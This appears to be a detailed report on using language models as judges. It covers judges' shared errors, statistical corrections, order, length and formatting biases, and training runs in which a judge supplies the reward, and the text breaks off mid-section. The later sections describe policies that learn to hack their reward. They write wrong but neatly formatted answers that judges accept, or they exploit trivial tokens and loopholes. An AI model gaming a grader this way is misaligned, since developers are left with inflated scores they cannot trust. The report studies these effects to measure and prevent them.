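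Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, including models from other developers. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in the written answers that the multiple-choice scores didn't measure. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so a judge from another company may be less independent than it seems.

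Shared mistakes limit what a developer gains by asking several judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10 per cent of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on 2.8 per cent. If all three share half of their mistakes, the majority will be wrong on about 5.8 per cent, and if they share all of them, on 10 per cent.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, tested fourteen models that wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged whether the feedback was valid. Most of them accepted nearly all the valid feedback but also accepted much of the invalid feedback. Because most of the judges make this error, a majority vote cannot remove it.

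### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. They determine the overall share it passes:

share judged to pass = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

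true share = (share judged to pass − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers (a TPR of 0.9) and 30 per cent of bad ones (an FPR of 0.3), and it passes 70 per cent of a model's answers overall. The true share of good answers is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 67 per cent. To check this, take 100 answers, 67 of them good. The judge passes about 60 of the good ones and 10 of the 33 bad ones, or 70 in total.

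In practice, the developer has to estimate the two rates from a sample that people have also labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine that sample with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The table shows the result of each method for this example, with 100 answers labelled by people and an unlimited number labelled by the judge.

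| Method | Standard error of the estimate | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels, without the judge | 4.7 points | 100 |
| The formula above (Rogan–Gladen) | 6.0 points | 62 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.1 points | 134 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.7 points | 162 |

The formula does worse here than ignoring the judge because it divides by 0.6, which magnifies errors in the estimated rates, and does not directly use the share of good answers in the human sample. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's estimated bias from its pass rate, much as Xia and colleagues did for preference labels. Maximum likelihood finds the true share and the two error rates that make all the observed labels most probable.

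Shen and colleagues' method puts limits on the error rates in the maximum-likelihood calculation, so that a small sample cannot produce implausible values. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

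All these methods require the answers checked by people to resemble the rest. If a judge scores models like itself more leniently, error rates measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. The Singapore team addressed this by fitting its correction to human annotations of feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, this reduced the largest error to 1.2 per cent, half that of the best combination of judges.

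A developer can also choose more carefully which answers people label, since expert labels can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Its method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and measures how closely the judge's scores agree with other models' scores on each one. People then label the subset on which this agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. Compared with using a single random subset, this reduced the average error in estimates of a judge's reliability by 18.7 per cent and the number of human labels needed by 32.5 per cent. The method could mislead if the models share mistakes, because their agreement would then be a poor guide to the judge's agreement with people.

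*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, by Dorner and colleagues, proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 99 per cent of the time. Even if the judge flags every wrong answer, it also flags an equal number of correct ones, so people still have to find out what share of the flagged answers are wrong. Estimating the model's accuracy then takes about half as many human labels as it would without the judge.

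Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller. In the earlier example, 100 human labels were as useful as 162, a saving of only 38 per cent, even though the judge was right on 83 per cent of answers and the model on only 67 per cent. The limit matters most to a laboratory testing a new model that may be better than any available judge. A reference answer can help by making the judge more accurate than the model it is grading, but someone still has to establish that the reference is right.

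## Experiments on what biases a model judge

A human-labelled sample can show how often a judge is wrong, but not what misleads it. To find that out, researchers change one feature that should not affect an answer's quality, such as its length or its place in the prompt, while keeping the content the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge prefers the answer that explains the low ferritin result to the one that says levels vary, but switches when a researcher adds an invented textbook reference to the worse answer. The reference may have caused the switch, but the judge might also have changed its verdict on a second look at the original pair. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore also repeated comparisons with nothing changed. Their framework, CALM, covers 12 biases, and they applied it to six judges from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4-Turbo kept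 84.6 per cent of its verdicts when one answer gained a fake citation and 85.6 per cent when nothing changed, so the citation had little apparent effect. The citation did influence ChatGPT, which kept 66.2 per cent of its verdicts with it and 90.6 per cent without it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, also separate bias from error. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with the pairs a judge gets right and measures the share it gets wrong after the change. A judge that prefers a medically wrong answer from the start may lack the knowledge to judge it, whatever the answer's length or tone.

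### The order of the answers

To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the judge picks the same answer both times for 80, whichever answer comes first for 15, and whichever comes second for 5. Order changes its choice on 20 per cent of the pairs, but its overall preference for the first position looks small, at 110 of 200 verdicts, or 55 per cent. If the 20 unstable pairs had split evenly between the two positions, the overall preference would be zero, although order would still change the judge's choice on 20 per cent of the pairs.

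*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias in 15 judges, using 22 tasks and more than 150,000 comparisons of answers from about 40 models. Chance could not explain the effect, which varied widely between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on how much the answers differed in quality and only weakly on text length.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why close pairs suffer most. Let q be the quality the judge assigns to an answer and b a bonus for coming first:

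P(judge picks the first answer) = sigmoid(q of first − q of second + b)

If b is 0.5, an answer that is better by 3 wins 97 per cent of the time when it comes first and 92 per cent when it comes second. An answer that is better by only 0.2 wins 67 per cent of the time when it comes first and 43 per cent when it comes second.

Newer judges are less sensitive to order, though how much less varies widely. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better answer from first to second place overturned 52.8 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts, 45.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's and 7.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 32 per cent of the verdicts of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 to 15 per cent of those of several MiniMax models. In Norman and colleagues' 21-judge study, the overall preference for one position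 ranged from almost nothing to 19 points.

Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, found a position preference of at most 0.04 in five recent judges and calls the bias negligible. But the test used two identical answers and let the judge declare a tie, which is an easier case than two different answers of similar quality.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik tested this on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5 to 68.2 per cent but helped the other four judges less. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, it lowered every judge's accuracy, including GPT-4o's, which fell from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent. LLMBar has no ties, so each conflict counted as a mistake, even though one of the two verdicts was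 right. A developer who needs a training label can instead average the two verdicts, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2, and give the pair little weight when the verdicts conflict.

### Length and formatting

Early judges strongly favoured long answers. In JudgeBiasBench, making the worse answer longer and the better one shorter overturned 66 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts. The figure was 41 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 22.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

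Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges, but when Soumik tested five of the same models on pairs of answers with the same facts, one padded and one not, three favoured the padded one. There were 50 pairs, and the padded answers were about 2.8 times as long. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was instead a complete answer with more than half of it cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time, so they can recognise useful length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding also swayed judges that read images as well as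 text, even more than order did.

Developers can correct for length after the judging. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares models with a baseline. Their method models the odds of winning as a function of the model, the question and the difference in length, then recalculates the win rate with the length term set to zero. If a model wins 65 per cent of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.62, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that, removing the length term leaves a log-odds of 0.22, or a win rate of about 55 per cent. Adding counts of headings, lists and bold text to the formula is known as style control. The correction depends on how well the formula separates length from quality. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction may remove credit the model deserves.

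Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared the same content as plain prose and as markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings and lists. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people also judged 30 of the pairs, because people might find formatted text easier to read too. In this small check, they chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

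Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference for markdown to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. A prompt that combined this reasoning with a rubric and order swapping raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent, the largest gain in the study. But it also raised Claude's preference for markdown slightly, to 0.73, so better agreement did not mean less bias. Soumik recommends stripping the formatting before judging, which would remove the preference but would also prevent the judge from crediting formatting that helps a reader.

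### Citations, tone and other cues

The other biases in CALM and JudgeBiasBench involve cues such as a citation, a confident tone or a claim that most people prefer one answer. Zhou and colleagues began with pairs of answers that people had compared. For most cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers to add the cue to the worse one and remove it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the team dropped any pair for which its choice differed from the original human choice. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each change overturned. The last column gives results for one of the scalar reward models that Liu and colleagues trained at Skywork AI. This model scores each answer separately, so it has no figures for cues that depend on a comparison.

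| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Citations | 28.2 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 20.4 |
| Confident tone | 35.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
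| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Specific details | 45.5 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Statement of gender | 16.3 | 10.3 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 15.2 |
| Statement of race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
| Claimed majority support | 43.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.6 | – |
| "Let me think" between answers | 13.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.7 | – |
| Better answer moved to second place | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 25.4 | – |

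Some of these changes are noise, because a judge can also switch from a wrong verdict to a right one. Over the whole benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell by nearly 22 points. For the Skywork reward model, the losses and gains were close enough that chance could explain the difference.

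The benchmark may also understate some biases. The team dropped any pair in which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the worse answer after the rewrite, because they assumed the rewrite had changed the answer's quality. But the cue may sometimes have biased Gemini instead, and those pairs would have been the most likely to mislead other judges too.

JudgeBiasBench's figures for emotional tone seem to contradict CALM, in which emotional rewriting was one of the strongest influences on judges. In CALM, GPT-4-Turbo kept 99 per cent of its verdicts on unchanged factual answers, but only 65 per cent after one answer was made emotional. Both results can be right, because CALM also found that judges tend to mark down emotional answers, especially fearful ones. JudgeBiasBench puts the emotion in the worse answer, which would help a judge with that bias reach the right verdict.

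The results on gender and race are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. Such a statement is out of place in an assistant's answer to a question about blood tests, so a judge might mark the answer down for irrelevance. Testing an equally irrelevant statement that mentions no social group would show how much of the effect is due to the group.

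To reduce these biases, Zhou and colleagues trained judges on biased examples. They used GPT-4o to write extra wrong answers containing a particular cue, then used GRPO to reward a judge for still choosing the right answer. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the share of overturned verdicts from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent, while the same training without the biased examples cut it only to 20.7 per cent. For a scalar reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 9.3 per cent after training on biased examples and 31.2 per cent after training on ordinary pairs. The model trained on biased examples was less accurate on JudgeBench, at 56.6 per cent against 60.6.

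The training may have replaced one bias with its opposite. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2 per cent of the original pairs but 83.7 per cent of the changed ones. A model that ignored the cues would do about equally well on both. The added cues appeared only in wrong answers in much of the training data, so the model could have learned to mark down any answer with a confident tone or neat formatting. The rewriting may also have made some of the worse answers easier to spot. Adding the cues to the better answers would help show which explanation is right.

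### A judge's own answers, and its students'

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own summaries more often than chance, and that models which were better at this also favoured their own summaries more. But a model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a test of self-preference has to separate bias from quality.

Ye and colleagues compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other models gave the same answers. GPT-4-Turbo gave its own answers an average of 6.98, 9.4 per cent higher than the 6.38 they received from the other models. ChatGPT scored its own answers 16.6 per cent lower than the others did. This comparison holds the quality of the answers constant, but it does not separate favouritism from general leniency. If GPT-4-Turbo also scored other models' answers 0.6 higher than the other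 judges did, the gap would not show favouritism. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves even after adjusting for accuracy.

In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four language models made 8,000 comparisons between definitions from five English dictionaries and definitions that the same four models had written. The judges were not told where each definition came from. They chose the one shown first 65.7 per cent of the time, and a model's preference for its own definitions reached 73.3 percentage points, the largest recent figure for this bias. The four judges agreed only moderately (κ = 0.36). A model can favour its own text without recognising it, because it writes the kind of definition it rates highly. The experiment does not show whether readers would have found the models' definitions better.

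A judge may also favour student models trained on text from its own model family. Dawei Li and colleagues called this preference leakage in 2025, and *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) lists it among the main known failures of model judges. To test for it, a researcher can train two copies of one base model, one on text from model X and the other on text from model Y, and have both X and Y compare the students' answers. Suppose X prefers its own student 60 per cent of the time, while Y prefers X's student only 45 per cent of the time. Because both judges compare the same answers, the 15-point gap comes from the judges, but it does not show which judge is more accurate.

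Preference leakage could have affected two of the training experiments described earlier, Sharma and colleagues' with GPT-4 and the Autodata team's with Kimi K2.6, because in each the same model supplied training data and graded the results. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk, but few developers disclose enough about their synthetic data for outsiders to know which families are unrelated.

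A panel of judges from several model families can outvote one model's preference for its own outputs, but not a preference that most of the judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured markdown, so a vote among them would usually favour it too. The panel experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* failed for a similar reason, because the judges' votes were not independent.

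### Searching for the cause

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of bias in a judge's internal state. They first had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without various cues. Negative cues had more effect than positive ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. A note that most reviewers had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

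The team then studied Llama and two other open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of cue, it took answers whose scores had changed markedly and estimated a common direction in which the internal state had shifted, much as Blank and colleagues did for the instruction to love owls. Adding this direction to the state for an answer without the cue lowered the score, much as the cue did. Subtracting it when the cue was present returned the score close to its original value. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had about half the effect of the matching one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

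The directions also helped predict which answers a judge would mark down unfairly. Given one case in which the score fell and one in which it didn't, a simple predictor ranked them correctly 82 per cent of the time on three benchmarks it had not been trained on. A language model that read only the text was right 63 per cent of the time. A developer with access to the judge's internal state could use such a predictor to send doubtful cases to a person. The experiment shows that moving the state in this direction is enough to change a score but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, judges may also reach biased scores in other ways.

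A judge's explanation may not mention what influenced the verdict, although reading it would be easier than running an experiment. Ye and colleagues found that judges praised answers in their explanations for fake citations. Judges also gave higher scores to answers described as revised, but their explanations never gave the revision as a reason.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels on texts affect the explanations model judges give. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two paraphrases of the same summary. One language model wrote both paraphrases, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels while leaving the texts unchanged. Even when a judge kept its verdict, its explanation could change to suit the label. This happened most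 with Mistral 7B, for which about 43 per cent of explanations matched the label, and rarely with three of the other models.

As a remedy, the team required judges to quote evidence for each criterion before scoring, and did not let them revise that evidence afterwards. When the team corrected swapped labels after the verdict, ordinary judges changed their choice in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 22 per cent for judges that gave evidence first. Part of this improvement probably comes from ties, because a judge with no preference has less to reverse. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82 to 94 per cent of the equivalent pairs ties, while the ordinary judges almost never did. Asking for reasoning on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, without quoted evidence, made the judges easier to sway with padding.

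The evidence that labels drove the verdicts is weaker. When correct labels changed the ordinary judges' verdicts, the changes all went in the direction the labels suggested. When the labels were swapped, almost none of the changes did, although a judge that followed labels should have followed them in both conditions. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

### Putting a limit on a measured bias

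Most of these remedies target one bias or change how the judge reasons. Feuer and colleagues instead adjust the scores so that any measured bias can move them only by a limited amount. They measure how much the scores change when, for example, someone reformats the answers. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result satisfies this condition:

P(change in the adjusted scores > τ) ≤ δ

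where τ is the largest acceptable change and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. On 500 questions from a benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto, with τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, the adjusted results of four judges kept a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings.

A developer can meet the guarantee's condition by shrinking all score differences, which makes a bias smaller in absolute terms but leaves it just as large relative to the gap between models. Suppose two models score 8.0 and 7.0, and reformatting can move a score by 0.8. Shrinking all differences to a tenth reduces the gap to 0.1 and the effect of reformatting to 0.08. Feuer and colleagues' formula sets an upper limit on the noise but no lower one, so it is the shrinking that meets the condition. The noise does stop readers from treating tiny differences as real. A high correlation with the original ranking also can't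 show that the bias has gone, because the original ranking contained it. The guarantee applies only to the chosen set of questions and to biases no larger than those the developer measured.

### Artificial changes and natural errors

All these tests assume that the change does not affect the answer's quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had three people check this for edits to scientific claims. The readers nearly always agreed that changes to formatting, tone or word order left a claim the same, but they often disagreed about added length. Some of the padding contained phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46 padded or expanded sentences, 67 per cent were judged by a majority of the readers to have changed the strength of the claim. After the team filtered out such phrases, the share fell to 11 per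 cent, but one reader still objected to many of the added descriptions. Some of what other studies count as length bias may therefore be a reasonable response to a change in meaning.

A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every bias test, because length, order and tone would not affect it. Chen and colleagues, who tested judges on whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, therefore also made small edits that should change the verdict. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened to more cases than when it had been made more certain. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 per cent of the time. Such a judge might well miss the difference between saying that a ferritin of 9 usually means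 depleted iron stores and saying that it always does.

In ordinary answers, surface features often correlate with quality, or at least with what people prefer. Chen and colleagues found that a rule using only such features could reproduce 67 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench. An artificial edit deliberately breaks this correlation, so it can show that a judge relies on a feature but not how often this causes wrong verdicts in practice. For example, if adding a fake citation overturns 10 per cent of correct verdicts, but fake citations appear in only 2 per cent of comparisons, they would overturn about 1 correct verdict in 500.

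A judge's mistakes on unedited answers can also have several causes at once. For example, a wrong explanation of a blood test may be long, confident and neatly formatted, and the judge may lack the medical knowledge to detect the error. Tests that change one feature at a time do not show how these effects combine, and tests that start from verdicts the judge got right leave out the cases in which it lacked the knowledge. To measure these mistakes, an expert in the subject must check the judge's verdicts on unedited answers.

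## Training experiments that use a model judge as the reward

When a model judge supplies the reward, the policy can learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Researchers measure this effect by training a policy against a judge, then checking its answers with an answer key not used in training.

### From a rubric to a reward

Moonshot and DeepSeek use rubrics to reward answers that no test can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the model that writes a rubric sorts its criteria into four groups. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks that an answer must include, important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes. The model also receives a reference answer, which it should treat only as guidance because a good answer may contain other things.

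During training, a judge reads each of the policy's answers and marks every criterion as met or not met. In the simplest version, the reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

With weights of 5, 3 and 1, for example, an answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 1) / 9, or 0.67.

Rubrics can also supplement a verifiable reward. An answer key for a mathematics problem checks the final answer but not the working, so a policy can earn full reward for a lucky guess. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps. It also cites a study that used answer keys for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture worked better than either reward alone.

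A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer in a group meets the same criteria, the scores are equal and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Some developers therefore change the rubrics during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies such evolving rubrics to a research agent, which searches the web and has to support its claims with passages it has found. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) compares several approaches on Qwen3-1.7B, using five measures from three tests of instruction following:

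| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.05 |
| Base rubrics | 53.54 |
| Rubrics adapted to the policy | 54.24 |
| Full method, which adapts the prompts to the policy | 55.07 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the gains are small, and the adapted rubrics beat the base ones on only three of the five measures. GPT-5-mini, the judge for the main results, also ranked the full method first, so the policy probably didn't just learn to suit one judge. Both judges could still share a bias that people don't have.

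### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Leo Gao and colleagues studied the over-optimisation of learned rewards in 2022. According to Wang's summary in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), training on the reward first helps and then hurts. Early on, the policy can raise its score by dropping plainly bad answers, which people would also mark down. As those run out, more of the gain comes from answers that the reward model overrates.

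One remedy for reward hacking was to combine several reward models, so that an answer had to satisfy all or most of them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that later studies found this reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that trivial pieces of text could make strong judges accept near-empty answers. A policy that finds such a text can earn reward without solving the problem. Zhao's group also released Master-RM, a reward model trained to resist these tricks. This training addresses superficial tricks, but a complete, fluent solution that contains a mistake is harder to guard against.

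### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judge them without a reference answer. Zhou then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers for DPO training, and ran the process twice. The policy had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent during training, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. Before training, the judge accepted about 96 per cent of correct answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones. In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose to 91 per cent, and hardly anything else changed. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly set out and shorter on average than those accepted before, but their arithmetic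 was wrong.

The judge's reward caused this. When Zhou repeated the training with an answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The table shows how often different judges accepted the wrong answers that the policy wrote after training on its own verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging as before | 91% |
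| Qwen3-4B, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, all of which must accept | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, writing its own answer before it compares | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1% |

A larger judge and a panel from three model families both accepted most of the wrong answers. With the panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent, because the policy had learned to write mistakes that judges in general accept.

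The remedy that worked was to make the judge commit to its own answer first. An independent judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of these problems, so its false acceptances should not exceed 7 per cent. When it was told to recompute the answer, its false acceptance rate was still far above that limit, probably because it followed the working it was shown. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same problem with GPT-4, which made fewer mistakes when it graded against a solution it had written earlier.

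The judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the training reward. This prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Here the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems and the policy only 20 per cent. A developer training its strongest model may not have a judge so much more capable than the policy. In a test on programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first reduced the errors of an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy is also harder to apply to essays and medical explanations, because two good answers may not match at all.

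The danger was also smaller when the policy made fewer mistakes. Qwen3-4B started at 84 per cent accuracy when it could reason before answering, and training on its own verdicts left a gap of only 9 percentage points between acceptance and accuracy. The outcome also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose but accuracy did not in three of five runs, and acceptance did not rise in the other two.

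### Whether a stronger judge is enough

Wang tested whether hacking depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge alone. In the first case, a mediocre judge should be safe for a weak enough policy, while in the second, even weak policies will fool it. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same kind of mathematics problem, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. None of the judges had a reference answer.

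The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 per cent of unseen problems at the start. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80 per cent of right answers.

| Judge | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
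|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Better judges took longer to exploit and accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but even the best still accepted nearly half of them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families gave very different results, so size alone was a poor guide to how well a judge would perform.

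To separate the two explanations, Wang measured the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). The gap was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion one. After about 26 steps, the 3-billion judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it had once rejected, while the 7-billion judge took 90 steps to reach that point. If the gap determined how quickly this happened, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long as the 7-billion one.

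This counts against the gap as the main explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two formally. The only clear correlation across all 12 was between the judge's AUC and how far it was eventually fooled (−0.69). The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that worries developers of the strongest models, because the one judge smaller than its policy solved about as many problems as the policy did.

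Unlike in Gao and colleagues' work, there was no clear early improvement. No combination raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. Using an answer key as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy gained nothing detectable even with the answer key, so its lack of progress cannot be due to the judges.

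Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy came to give its usual answer more often but did not solve more problems. A developer watching the training could easily have missed this, because by step 50 the policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points. Its accuracy when it always chose the most probable token had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

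A policy can exploit a judge's mistake only if it writes an answer that triggers the mistake. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a check in which a judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only 5 answers of the relevant kinds in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. Forecasting reward hacking therefore requires knowing how often the judge errs on each kind of answer and how often the policy writes that kind.

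### How twelve verdicts removed a category

A judge can also reject right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined what a student model learns from such mistakes. Its 814 training runs used two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had to answer a short factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained a student with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 others.

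At the default threshold, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and students trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35 per cent of answers, so it rejected many that it scored as probably right. For example, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 chance of being correct and its threshold was above 0.98.

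Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Before training, Llama had also correctly named 187 former-state capitals that did not appear in training. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of them. It no longer named a capital for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, but it still did for Kazakhstan and the United States.

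The student model had retained most of the capitals it had been refusing to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94 per cent of them.

To test whether the 12 verdicts were the cause, they copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those answers. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each student then refused to name.

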